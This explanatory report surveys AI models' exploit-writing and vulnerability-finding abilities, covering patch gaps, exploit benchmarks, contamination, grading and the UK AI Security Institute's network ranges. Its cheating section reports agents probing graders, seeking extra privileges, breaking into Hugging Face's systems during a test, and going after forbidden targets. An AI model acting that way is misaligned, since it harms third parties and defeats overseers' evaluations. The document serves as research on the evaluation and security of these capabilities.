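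Trajectory Labs later spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 on a set of publicly documented vulnerabilities but did not get a complete exploit from that model alone. Four sessions ended in an exploit, but a second, weaker model had supplied the critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1.

### Less time to patch

The usual update schedules are based on the assumption that attackers will need weeks to turn a patch into an exploit. If they need hours, they can attack during most of the patch gap instead of only its last few days.

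A Firefox fix appeared in Mozilla's public code 18 days before the corresponding release, and Mythos Preview wrote its first exploit within an hour of receiving it. Even a user who installed every update immediately would have been exposed for most of those 18 days, although an attacker would still have needed a way out of the sandbox. Microsoft publishes and ships its Windows fixes on the same day, so the delay comes from organisations taking time to install them. At the median patching time in Verizon's study, an attacker would have about six weeks.

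Faster exploit writing also makes it harder to decide which patches can wait. Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws. Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept that caused crashes for 13 of those 14, and a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely". The crashes are only weak evidence against the ratings, but the full exploit is stronger evidence. Xiao and colleagues suggest that Microsoft may need to revise its rating system, which is calibrated to human researchers.

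The obvious response is to release and install patches faster. Mozilla now ships minor Firefox updates roughly weekly instead of monthly, and Chrome also updates weekly. Ament and colleagues think this may still be too slow, because GLM 5.3 needed at most two days per exploit. They recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. This would help Firefox users most, because Firefox's public code can currently reveal a flaw weeks before the update arrives.

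Keeping a fix private may not be enough if people know that a flaw exists. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose agents found an exploit before the public patch, knowing only roughly what the problem was. Open-source projects often tell a limited group about a flaw while they prepare a fix. Willison, commenting on the same case, wrote that these projects would need new processes. The Windows results show that keeping the source code closed does not solve the problem either.

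Installing patches faster carries risks. Organisations roll out updates in stages partly so that a faulty one does not break every machine at once. Industrial control systems and medical devices are also hard to update quickly, because they often have fixed maintenance periods or must run without interruption. Xiao and colleagues expect these systems to become more exposed as exploits get cheaper.

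Attackers are already using agents this way. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in an investment firm's newsletter, cites a campaign documented by the security company GreyNoise. An attacker's agents wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and broke into a first victim less than four hours after starting work. Even Windows Autopatch typically would not have offered a fix to every machine within four days of its release.

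Xiao and colleagues consider reducing the number of exploitable flaws a more durable solution than faster patching. Developers can rewrite critical components in programming languages that prevent common memory errors, or add defences that block whole classes of exploit. They can also use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox 150, according to The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose*. But attackers can study each patch to target users who haven't installed it, so a large clean-up makes prompt updating more important.

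## Benchmarks that count working exploits

In the Firefox and Windows experiments, Anthropic chose the targets and tested only its own models. A benchmark fixes the targets and the grading in advance, so researchers can run the same test on models from different developers. Older benchmarks mostly counted crashes or used small, artificial targets. In May 2026 researchers published results from three benchmarks that count working exploits for real flaws: ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SCONE-bench.

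### How to check an exploit

A model's claim to have broken into a program is poor evidence, because models make mistakes and sometimes invent results. A benchmark can instead require something that is only possible with a working exploit, such as reading a secret, as in Anthropic's Firefox tests. The secret changes with every run, so the model cannot have learned it in training.

A correct secret shows that the model got in, but not how. The model may have used a different flaw from the one in the task, or a mistake in the test environment. ExploitBench and ExploitGym handle this problem differently.

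### ExploitBench

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) tested nine models on 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and Edge. V8 is hard to exploit. Google pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of such a flaw against the version in use, even if the flaw is already public.

The agent receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch, but no proof of concept. It has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool. V8's own sandbox, which isolates the memory that holds a web page's objects, stays on. An exploit with full marks would control roughly one browser tab, but would still be inside the separate outer sandbox around the browser's page process.

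Lee and Brumley divide exploitation into 16 capabilities in five tiers, so a model that stops halfway still gets a meaningful score. The table shows on how many of the 41 flaws each model reached each tier at least once in three attempts.

| Tier | What the model must do | Automatic check | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Reach the patched code | Record which lines ran | 41 | 41 | 41 |
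| 4 | Trigger the flaw | Compare the unpatched and patched versions | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| 3 | Gain abilities inside V8's sandbox | Random challenges | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| 2 | Reach memory outside V8's sandbox | Random challenges | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | Take control of the program | A random task that requires control | 18 | 1 | 0 |

For the top three tiers, the grader runs each submission three times, each with a different memory layout, and gives credit only if all three runs succeed. Reaching the lowest tier is weak evidence of skill, because the patch already shows where the flaw is, and some patches also include a test that triggers it.

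All eight public models usually reached the flawed code, but almost none got past V8's sandbox. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 flaws in the first set of runs. In a second set, the harness prompted models to continue when they stopped early and to wrap up when their turns were running out, and Mythos Preview succeeded on 16 flaws. Cheng and colleagues report that, across both sets, it exploited 21 of the 41 flaws at least once in six attempts. Its success was fairly repeatable. On the 18 flaws it exploited in the first set, it typically succeeded in two of three attempts.

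GPT-5.5 exploited one flaw far enough to take control of the program, but not to run its own code. When Lee and Brumley ran the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it completed the exploit for $17.80. The harness therefore made some difference, but much less than the choice of model.

The two teams disagree about who ran the tests. Lee and Brumley write that they ran every experiment themselves and that Anthropic only supplied credits. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that it ran all the Claude models and that the benchmark's authors verified the results. Lee and Brumley published the transcripts for the public models but not for Mythos Preview, so outsiders cannot use them to settle the disagreement.

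### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers much more software. It contains 898 patched flaws: 520 in ordinary programs such as the video tool FFmpeg, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent is given a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has one attempt, of at most two hours, to run code that can retrieve a protected secret. The target's standard defences are off by default.

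Academic researchers designed the benchmark. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the authors, and Anthropic ran the trials of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Under the strict definition, an attempt succeeds only if the agent obtains the secret and a language model judges that it used the intended flaw.

| Model | Secret retrieved | Intended flaw used | Still successful with defences on |
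|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of the 898 tasks, but some of the tasks are probably impossible. Many of the flaws come from automated testing tools that look for crashes, and not every crash can lead to code execution. The benchmark's authors told Epoch AI that 60% to 70% of the flaws probably allow it with defences off. Epoch AI used the midpoint:

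- 65% of 898 is about 584 solvable tasks.
- 157 divided by 584 is about 27%.

If 60% of the benchmark were solvable, the adjusted score would be 29%, and if 70% were, it would be 25%. The adjustment raises every model's score by the same factor, so it does not change their ranking. It matters more as models improve, because a model that solved everything solvable would score only about 65% on the original scale.

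The time limit also lowers some models' scores. In a separate test with six hours per task, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. Mythos Preview's result of 157 therefore underestimates what it could do with more time.

Wang and colleagues repeated only the successful tasks with defences on. Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes and GPT-5.5 kept 18%. The defences also widened the gap between the two models. On V8, Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 38 to 27 with defences off and by 17 to 3 with them on. This largely explains why GPT-5.5 looks close to Mythos Preview on ExploitGym but far behind on ExploitBench, where V8's sandbox is always on.

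Neither model was better at everything, but GPT-5.5 did better on kernel flaws. It exploited 22 of them, while Mythos Preview exploited 12. With defences on, GPT-5.5 exploited 8 and Mythos Preview 3.

### SCONE-bench

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. Anthropic helped develop SCONE-bench, which originally consisted of 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on 12 contracts with exploits reported after 1 January 2026, the latest date in any tested model's training data. Each model had eight attempts per contract to find the flaw itself and steal the contract's money in a simulation.

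Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million in simulated money, compared with about $20 million for the next-best model. The researchers valued each simulated theft at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft.

Theft is easy to verify, since the grader only has to check how much money the model gained. But the dollar total is a rough measure of skill, because one contract that holds a lot of money can outweigh several that hold little. Cheng and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's 75% lead in money largely to its being the only model to exploit every contract, so the lead may come from very few contracts. The same problem affects their estimate that simulated revenue has doubled every 0.7 months since Claude Opus 4.5.

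### How quickly the scores became outdated

CVE-Bench, a 2025 benchmark from Kang's group, has 40 web applications with known flaws. The best agents at the time exploited up to 13% of them. By September 2026, OpenAI had stopped using CVE-Bench because its models had saturated it, meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum for the benchmark to separate them.

CyberGym, the predecessor of ExploitGym, tests models on 1,507 flaws but requires only a proof of concept that causes a crash. The top score in its original 2025 study was about 20%. In June 2026, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber (a model for vetted defenders), 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 81.8% for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI suspects CyberGym is essentially saturated. About 5% of its descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and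 the instructions do not make clear that the model must use only that flaw.

ExploitBench lasted less than four months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch announcement of September 2026, gives these scores:

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | OpenAI's newer V8 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not given | 30.4% | Not given |
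| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% | Not given |

In OpenAI's scoring of ExploitBench, a model gets full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts ends in arbitrary code execution. Otherwise it gets partial credit for the share of the 16 capabilities it reached. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, which means it ran its own code on all 41 flaws, compared with 21 for Mythos Preview in the spring. GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5% includes partial credit, so Sol completed exploits for fewer than 78.5% of the flaws.

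OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a revised version of ExploitGym with 869 tasks. It removed the time limit but capped the amount of text the model could produce. GPT-6 Astra solved 42.4% of the tasks, or roughly two-thirds of the solvable ones if about 65% are solvable. This score is not directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 17%, which came from two-hour attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol is a better baseline because OpenAI also tested it without a time limit.

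### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include material from the test. All 41 ExploitBench flaws were public before the benchmark appeared, and some had published accounts of how to exploit them. Lee and Brumley expected the changing memory layouts to defeat copied exploits. They saw models recalling general techniques but did not claim to have ruled out memorisation. A model could still remember the plan of an old exploit and write a new version that passes.

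OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated GPT-6 Astra's perfect score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different V8 flaw, made public in 2024, and exploited that one to run its own code. Mythos Preview had exploited the assigned flaw, using an approach that Lee had once dismissed as too complex.

To avoid contamination, OpenAI built a test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's training data ended. The model scored 39.0%. Contamination may explain only part of the drop from 100%, because the new test also includes official Chrome releases, and OpenAI warns that some of the flaws may not permit code execution under the test's conditions.

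The scoring probably changed as well. A score of 39.0% on 20 flaws equals 7.8 flaws, so it is presumably an average over repeated attempts. The ExploitBench score counts the best of five attempts, which usually gives a higher number. The published numbers do not separate the effect of contamination from the other causes, so it may explain much of the drop or only a little.

Comparing models on the new set is more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when it ran into the benchmark's turn limit less often. GPT-6 Astra was at least three times as successful on flaws too recent for it to have read about. This is good evidence that it is better at writing exploits than GPT-5.6 Sol, even if the 100% score overstates the improvement.

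ExploitGym is somewhat less exposed to memorised solutions, because complete exploits do not exist for many of its tasks. Memorisation was not a problem for SCONE-bench's 12 contracts in May, but later training data may include reports of the thefts from those contracts.

### Cheating and model judges

An agent may look for shortcuts to the required result. Lee and Brumley audited 615 runs and found 429 submissions with fixed memory addresses, which would fail as soon as the memory layout changed. In another 19 cases, agents tried to inspect the grader or gain extra privileges on the test machine. None of these attempts earned credit.

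Models looking for shortcuts can also go outside the test. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were running ExploitGym at the time. The revised version of ExploitGym keeps the agent offline throughout. OpenAI also built a test for this behaviour from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, adding forbidden targets that a model might go after to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after them in about half the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

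Mythos Preview retrieved 226 secrets, but 69 of them came from flaws other than the intended one, leaving 157 strict successes. The total is a better guide to danger because a real attacker would not care which flaw worked. The strict count is more useful to a defender who wants to know how serious a particular flaw is. The difference between the two counts was large for the strongest models, including GPT-5.5, which retrieved 90 secrets by unintended routes.

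Lee and Brumley avoid model judges because they can be biased or inconsistent, and argue that their automatic checks make a judge unnecessary. GPT-6 Astra provided a counterexample when it exploited a different V8 flaw from the one it was assigned. The checks correctly confirmed code execution, but this did not show that the model could exploit the assigned flaw. OpenAI had a similar problem with SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark for finding flaws in browser engines. The benchmark's public grader could not reliably identify which flaw had caused a crash, so OpenAI added an agent to investigate.

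Wang and colleagues compared two of the judges with human experts on 58 successful runs. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56, and both times it erred, it credited a model with using the intended flaw when the model had used another. For most of the benchmark, both judges assessed every success, and people resolved the cases where the judges disagreed.

Anthropic's own runs, however, used only the Claude judge, so Mythos Preview's count of 157 depends on a judge that is more lenient and comes from the same developer. The error is probably small. Claude wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 runs that the experts had rejected, and at that rate about five of the 157 would be mistakes. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but even 20 mistakes would leave Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5.

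### Epoch AI's combined index

Epoch AI combined benchmarks into an index because individual benchmarks saturate and favour different models. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-bench and the AI Security Institute's simulated networks.

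Epoch AI found that its conclusions held if at least 50% of ExploitGym tasks are solvable, so the result does not depend much on the exact share. The mixture of sources is a bigger weakness, since many scores come from developers that tested their own models under different conditions. For SCONE-bench, Epoch AI compared Mythos Preview's perfect score on the 12 recent contracts with other models' scores that came mostly from the larger, older set. This could have shifted the estimate in either direction, depending on which set is harder.

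The index predates GPT-6 Astra, so it does not show that Anthropic stayed ahead.

### Which results had safeguards off

Most of the high scores come from models tested without their usual safeguards. Wang and colleagues ran their main ExploitGym tests through trusted-access programmes that switched off the filters on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Refusal training remained in place, and GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without production safeguards, but the public version refuses even to write proofs of concept. Mythos Preview was never a public product, so its results are not evidence about public safeguards either. Cheng and colleagues do not state the safeguard settings for SCONE-bench.

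Wang and colleagues ran one test with safeguards on. GPT-5.5 had exploited 120 flaws without OpenAI's default filters, but exploited none once the researchers restored them. The filters blocked 88.2% of attempts before the agent used any tools. In the rest, the agent explored the target but made no progress towards an exploit. The researchers used their ordinary instructions and did not try to disguise the request. The filters therefore stopped someone who openly asked for an exploit, which is much easier than stopping a determined attacker.

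In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley used the public models through their ordinary developer interfaces and mention no disabled safeguards, yet GPT-5.5 completed one exploit in Codex. If OpenAI's default filters were on, they failed to block a working exploit for a widely used browser engine. But the researchers' account may have had vetted access, or the filters may have reacted differently to the two benchmarks' instructions. Lee and Brumley were not trying to test safeguards, and without those details their result is only weak evidence that the filters failed.

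## How new are the vulnerabilities and techniques that models find?

The benchmarks mostly use flaws that people had already found and fixed, so high scores on them do not show that a model can discover anything new. There is a great deal of other evidence that models can find unknown flaws of a familiar kind, such as a missing check in a file that nobody had read closely. There is some evidence that they can find new ways to exploit flaws that are already public, and very little that they can discover new classes of vulnerability, which are types of mistake that security researchers did not know to look for.

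### Unknown flaws of familiar kinds

Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on zero-days because a model cannot look up a flaw that nobody has reported. They ran the model on open-source programs in isolated environments, and for almost all of the flaws it found, it needed no human help after the first instruction.

The oldest vulnerability was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary internet connections, but not take control of it. OpenBSD's developers have since patched the flaw. It was the most serious of several dozen findings from about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, which cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found it cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

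The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service uses. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Human reviewers and automated testing tools had missed it since then. Carlini and colleagues do not consider it critical and think it would be hard to exploit. The search took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. In version 8.1, FFmpeg's developers fixed three of the flaws that the search uncovered.

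The best confirmation comes from Firefox, because its maker reported the result. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities identified by an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla writes that a single such flaw in a well-defended program would have caused a "red-alert" in 2025. The announcement does not break down the total by severity, so it is hard to compare with the 22 vulnerabilities Opus 4.6 found in Firefox a few months earlier.

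Anthropic also said in April that it had identified thousands more high-severity and critical flaws. Outsiders could not check most of these, because developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. Anthropic hired security contractors to review 198 of the reports by hand. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. But Anthropic sent the most serious reports for review first, so these rates may not hold for the rest.

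### The objection from curl

curl is a program for transferring data, with billions of installations in phones, cars and servers. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) and a related post, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes what happened when someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned its code. The scan produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team accepted only one of them, with low severity. Epoch AI counts the other four as false positives, but Stenberg's own account is slightly kinder: three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also turned up about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, nearly all of them real.

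Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing", because he saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including perhaps a dozen published vulnerabilities.

Curl was an unusually hard target, as Stenberg acknowledges, because earlier tools had removed the easier flaws. But the project soon had 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, and it had confirmed 81 for the year by November. The scan therefore missed many flaws, which supports Stenberg's low opinion of the result, but a single scan is a limited test of what the model could find with repeated attempts.

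curl later joined a free scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. In Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, he reports that the first batch contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities:

| Verdict of curl's maintainers | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last of these recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but thought they labeled far too many bugs as vulnerabilities. His team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which partly explains the low acceptance rate. Even so, the contrast with the contractors' 89% agreement suggests that severity ratings depend heavily on who checks them.

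curl's low-severity results are probably not typical of other software. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports Google's finding that flaws discovered by AI are more likely to allow remote code execution, which means running code on a machine from elsewhere on the network.

### Recognising a flaw and finding one

AISLE, a startup that sells an AI system for finding flaws, argues that the system around a model matters more than the model. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by its founder Stanislav Fort, describes giving small, cheap models the code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight models recognised a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, which Mythos Preview had found and exploited by itself. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One open-weight model explained it fully and another partly, but most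 of the rest missed the central error, and one classified the code as robust.

Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a whole codebase. Fort gave the models the right function, often with a hint about what to consider. In a real search, a model would have to pick that function out of millions of lines. Fort acknowledges this and describes the results as an upper bound on what the models could do in a fully autonomous scan.

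A model that calls all code vulnerable would also pass such a test. After a critic raised this problem, Fort tested the models on the patched version of the FreeBSD function, and most of them still reported a flaw in it.

He then built a simple program that has a cheap model examine every file in a codebase and review its own findings. In Fort's *System Over Model*, he first tests it on the whole file that contained the FreeBSD flaw, about 1,650 lines long. Three models took part in both experiments, with three runs for each version of the code:

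| Model | Found the flaw, given the function | False alarms on the repaired function | Found the flaw, given the file | False alarms on the repaired file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Across the three models, false alarms fell from four in nine runs to one in nine, but successful detections also fell, from nine to six. The numbers are too small to rank the models, but they show that better filtering can make a weak model more useful, though it also makes the model miss some flaws.

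To answer more directly, Fort scanned FreeBSD's entire kernel, about 35,000 files, with the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The scan took ten hours and produced hundreds of possible flaws. He examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked with AI coding assistants and found several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team began investigating another that was about 26 years old. Fort estimates that the computing for all the weekend's experiments cost less than $100.

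This refutes the strongest version of the objection, that cheap models can recognise flaws only when someone points them out. It does not show that cheap models match Mythos Preview. Fort does not report how many of the hundreds of candidates were false, and the severity of his best find was still undecided. He expects his simple program to miss many of the flaws that AISLE's full product had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar repeated the search on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the known flaw at first, but clearbluejar qualified that result after rerunning the test.

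AISLE's full product is stronger evidence for its case. By AISLE's count, FreeBSD credited it with three security advisories in the spring of 2026, the same number as Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini using Claude. AISLE's system combines several models with software that security experts designed, so its record doesn't show what small models can do alone. But the system had found OpenSSL flaws more than 25 years old before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A flaw's age is therefore a poor guide to how powerful a model must be to find it.

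### Better models or more searching

Epoch AI looked for a wider effect by counting high-severity and critical vulnerabilities at 21 organisations, focusing on companies that had used Mythos Preview to secure their software. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the model's release, but also with a surge in spending. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much searching with them.

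A test by Carlini and colleagues comes closer to separating the two explanations, because every model had the same number of attempts. Each model made one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Anthropic graded the worst crash from each run on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control of the program.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each produced about 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest severity grades, compared with 595 for Mythos Preview. Neither older model got beyond the third grade, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets. The number of attempts does not explain this difference, although a run with Mythos Preview may well have cost more.

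Crashes roughly doubled, while complete takeovers rose from zero to ten. This fits Epoch AI's finding that exploit development advanced more clearly than discovery. In discovery, Epoch AI thinks the model's advantages are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. curl's experience in November supports only the first. Of the 45 reports, 41 identified real problems, but the scanner incorrectly rated the importance of most of them. Stenberg did not know which model Anthropic had used.

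Later discoveries suggest that a successful search can be cheap. *AI Is Breaking the Entire Structure of Software That Powers the World* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a researcher at the security firm Calif used a GPT-6 cyber model from OpenAI to find a critical flaw in Java, a programming language common in business software. Finding the flaw took an hour, writing an exploit took two more, and using the model cost less than $200. Oracle, which maintains Java, released a critical patch the same day, according to *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (TechSpot, 2026). *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) ranks an OpenAI model's discovery of a flaw in PHP, a language used by much of the web, among the most consequential discoveries by AI so far.

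Some searches do not need a restricted model. Greg Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, used two free models and in six hours found a critical flaw in an add-on for the website software WordPress. More than 40,000 sites used the add-on (Otto, 2026, *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*). Small add-ons are much easier targets than Firefox or OpenBSD. People rarely report searches that find nothing, so these cases show that a low-cost search can succeed, but not how often.

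### New ways to exploit known flaws

The best evidence for a new exploitation technique comes from ExploitBench. The public exploits for one known flaw in Chrome's V8 engine worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time, which matters to an attacker who may get only one attempt. Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's two authors, had privately discussed the plan it used with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, but the two experts had quickly dismissed it as too complex. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as writing that Mythos Preview carried it out "cleanly and flawlessly", without any public information about the technique.

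Lee is well placed to judge and does not work for Anthropic, so his account is good evidence that the model did more than copy a published exploit. But two people had already thought of the plan, and the model made it work.

Bugcrowd, the security company where Lee's co-author David Brumley works, writes that Mythos Preview often went further than experts have publicly demonstrated. But people who can sell a browser exploit have good reason to keep their best methods secret, so nobody outside that market can be sure that a technique is new.

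Fort's experiments suggest that this ability is less common than recognising flaws. He told several small models about a practical obstacle that Mythos Preview had overcome when exploiting the FreeBSD flaw, and none proposed the same solution. Some suggested alternatives that he found plausible but did not test. Fort accepts that this creative step distinguishes models like Mythos Preview, but he expects the gap to narrow when smaller models can use tools.

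Much of the novelty may come from combining old methods. *When Machines Find What Humans Missed for Decades*, by the security company Radware, argues that models are good at connecting techniques that people have known for a decade but never put together. Its example is an attack on web servers that Calif discovered using OpenAI's Codex. Such combinations can be hard for people to follow. According to an anecdotal estimate from OpenAI, reported in the newsletter tl;dr sec, researchers often need two to five times as long to understand an exploit as the model took to find the flaw and write the exploit. Defenders can run the exploit to confirm that it works, but they may need to understand it to fix the cause properly.

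### New classes of vulnerability

Through spring 2026, the organisations that had examined the most AI-found flaws reported no new kinds. Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen. It also doubts that future models will uncover entirely new forms of vulnerability, because people design software like Firefox in separate parts so that they can reason about it. Stenberg likewise wrote that AI tools find new instances of known kinds of error, and that he had not seen any tool report a new kind of vulnerability.

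Mozilla's observation is weaker evidence against new classes of vulnerability than it may appear. Human researchers have discovered new classes before, so a flaw that an expert could find might still belong to a new class. Mozilla's prediction also depends on people being able to understand programs, and Mozilla warns in a footnote that they might not understand software written with more AI.

Counts of published flaws are consistent with what Mozilla and Stenberg report. Securin's *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* finds that memory corruption accounts for 57.7% of the categories assigned to AI-discovered flaws, compared with 19.0% for all flaws catalogued in 2026. The share is higher partly because of what people ask models to look for. Carlini and colleagues, for example, concentrated on memory errors because automatic tools can confirm them. These counts also rely on a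 standard list of categories, so they are unlikely to reveal a flaw that fits none of them.

A counterexample came in August 2026 from James Kettle, research director at the web-security company PortSwigger, who built an AI system called the HTTP Terminator to invent attacks on the way websites handle requests. He chose these attacks because he had studied them for four years and could tell whether an idea was new. According to PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), the system generated 30,000 ideas from technical specifications, tested them on live websites whose owners permit such research, and confirmed about 700 vulnerable systems. One model refused to help build part of the system, but the project continued.

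Working alone, the system found new techniques within a class of attack that Kettle already knew. He and the system discovered a new class together, which he named Shared-Parser Confusion. Hughes (2026), in *Can AI invent new attack techniques?*, explains that Kettle contributed most when one discovery could lead to the next, by choosing which odd results to pursue. This is evidence that an expert and an AI system can discover a new class of attack together, but not that a model can do so alone.

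The claim that the class is new also rests mainly on Kettle's own judgement. He is a leading expert on the subject, but PortSwigger sells an AI testing product that his research helped shape. Researchers can disagree about where one class ends and another begins, so others may come to regard this one as a variant of an older class.

In *Can AI do novel security research?*, Kettle (2026) also asked models to come up with a technique that he had devised but never published, so they could not have read about it. The best models from OpenAI and Anthropic at the time never succeeded when he asked a general question, and succeeded 5% of the time when he narrowed the problem. Giving them a related idea reduced the rate to zero, because they followed the example too closely. When he tried the same hint with GPT-5.6 Sol shortly before publication, it succeeded 30% of the time. That is a large improvement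 within one project, but it still depended on a question and a hint from someone who already knew the answer.

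## The UK government's tests on simulated networks

Breaking into a company usually takes more than one exploit. An attacker has to find the machines on a network, choose a target and use one compromised machine to reach the next. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can do this without human help. AISI is part of a government department and does not sell models, so it has less reason than Anthropic or OpenAI to exaggerate or understate what models can do. It still needs developers' cooperation to test models before release or with safeguards disabled.

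### Capture-the-flag tasks

AISI has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023. It began by questioning chatbots, then gave models capture-the-flag tasks. In these, a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag", like the secret files in Anthropic's Firefox tests.

The tasks have four levels of difficulty, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at that level. AISI averaged the results over five runs and allowed each run up to 50 million tokens.

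Even an expert task tests skills only in isolation. A model that can break into one web server may still be unable to work out what to do next. AISI built cyber ranges to test longer attacks.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next-best model.

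Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It got stuck in the sections with ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial machinery.

AISI later received a newer version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

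Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The exact binomial method gives a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65% for three successes and 26% to 88% for six, so the improvement on The Last Ones could be due to chance. Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed it before.

Both ranges were easy targets in some respects. The models started with access to the network, faced no defenders, and were not penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

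### Why larger computing budgets raise scores

AISI gave each run on these ranges up to 100 million tokens. An agent uses tokens for every command it writes and every result it reads, and the run ends at the limit even if the agent is still making progress. Mythos Preview's performance kept improving up to the limit, and AISI expects it would have done better with more tokens.

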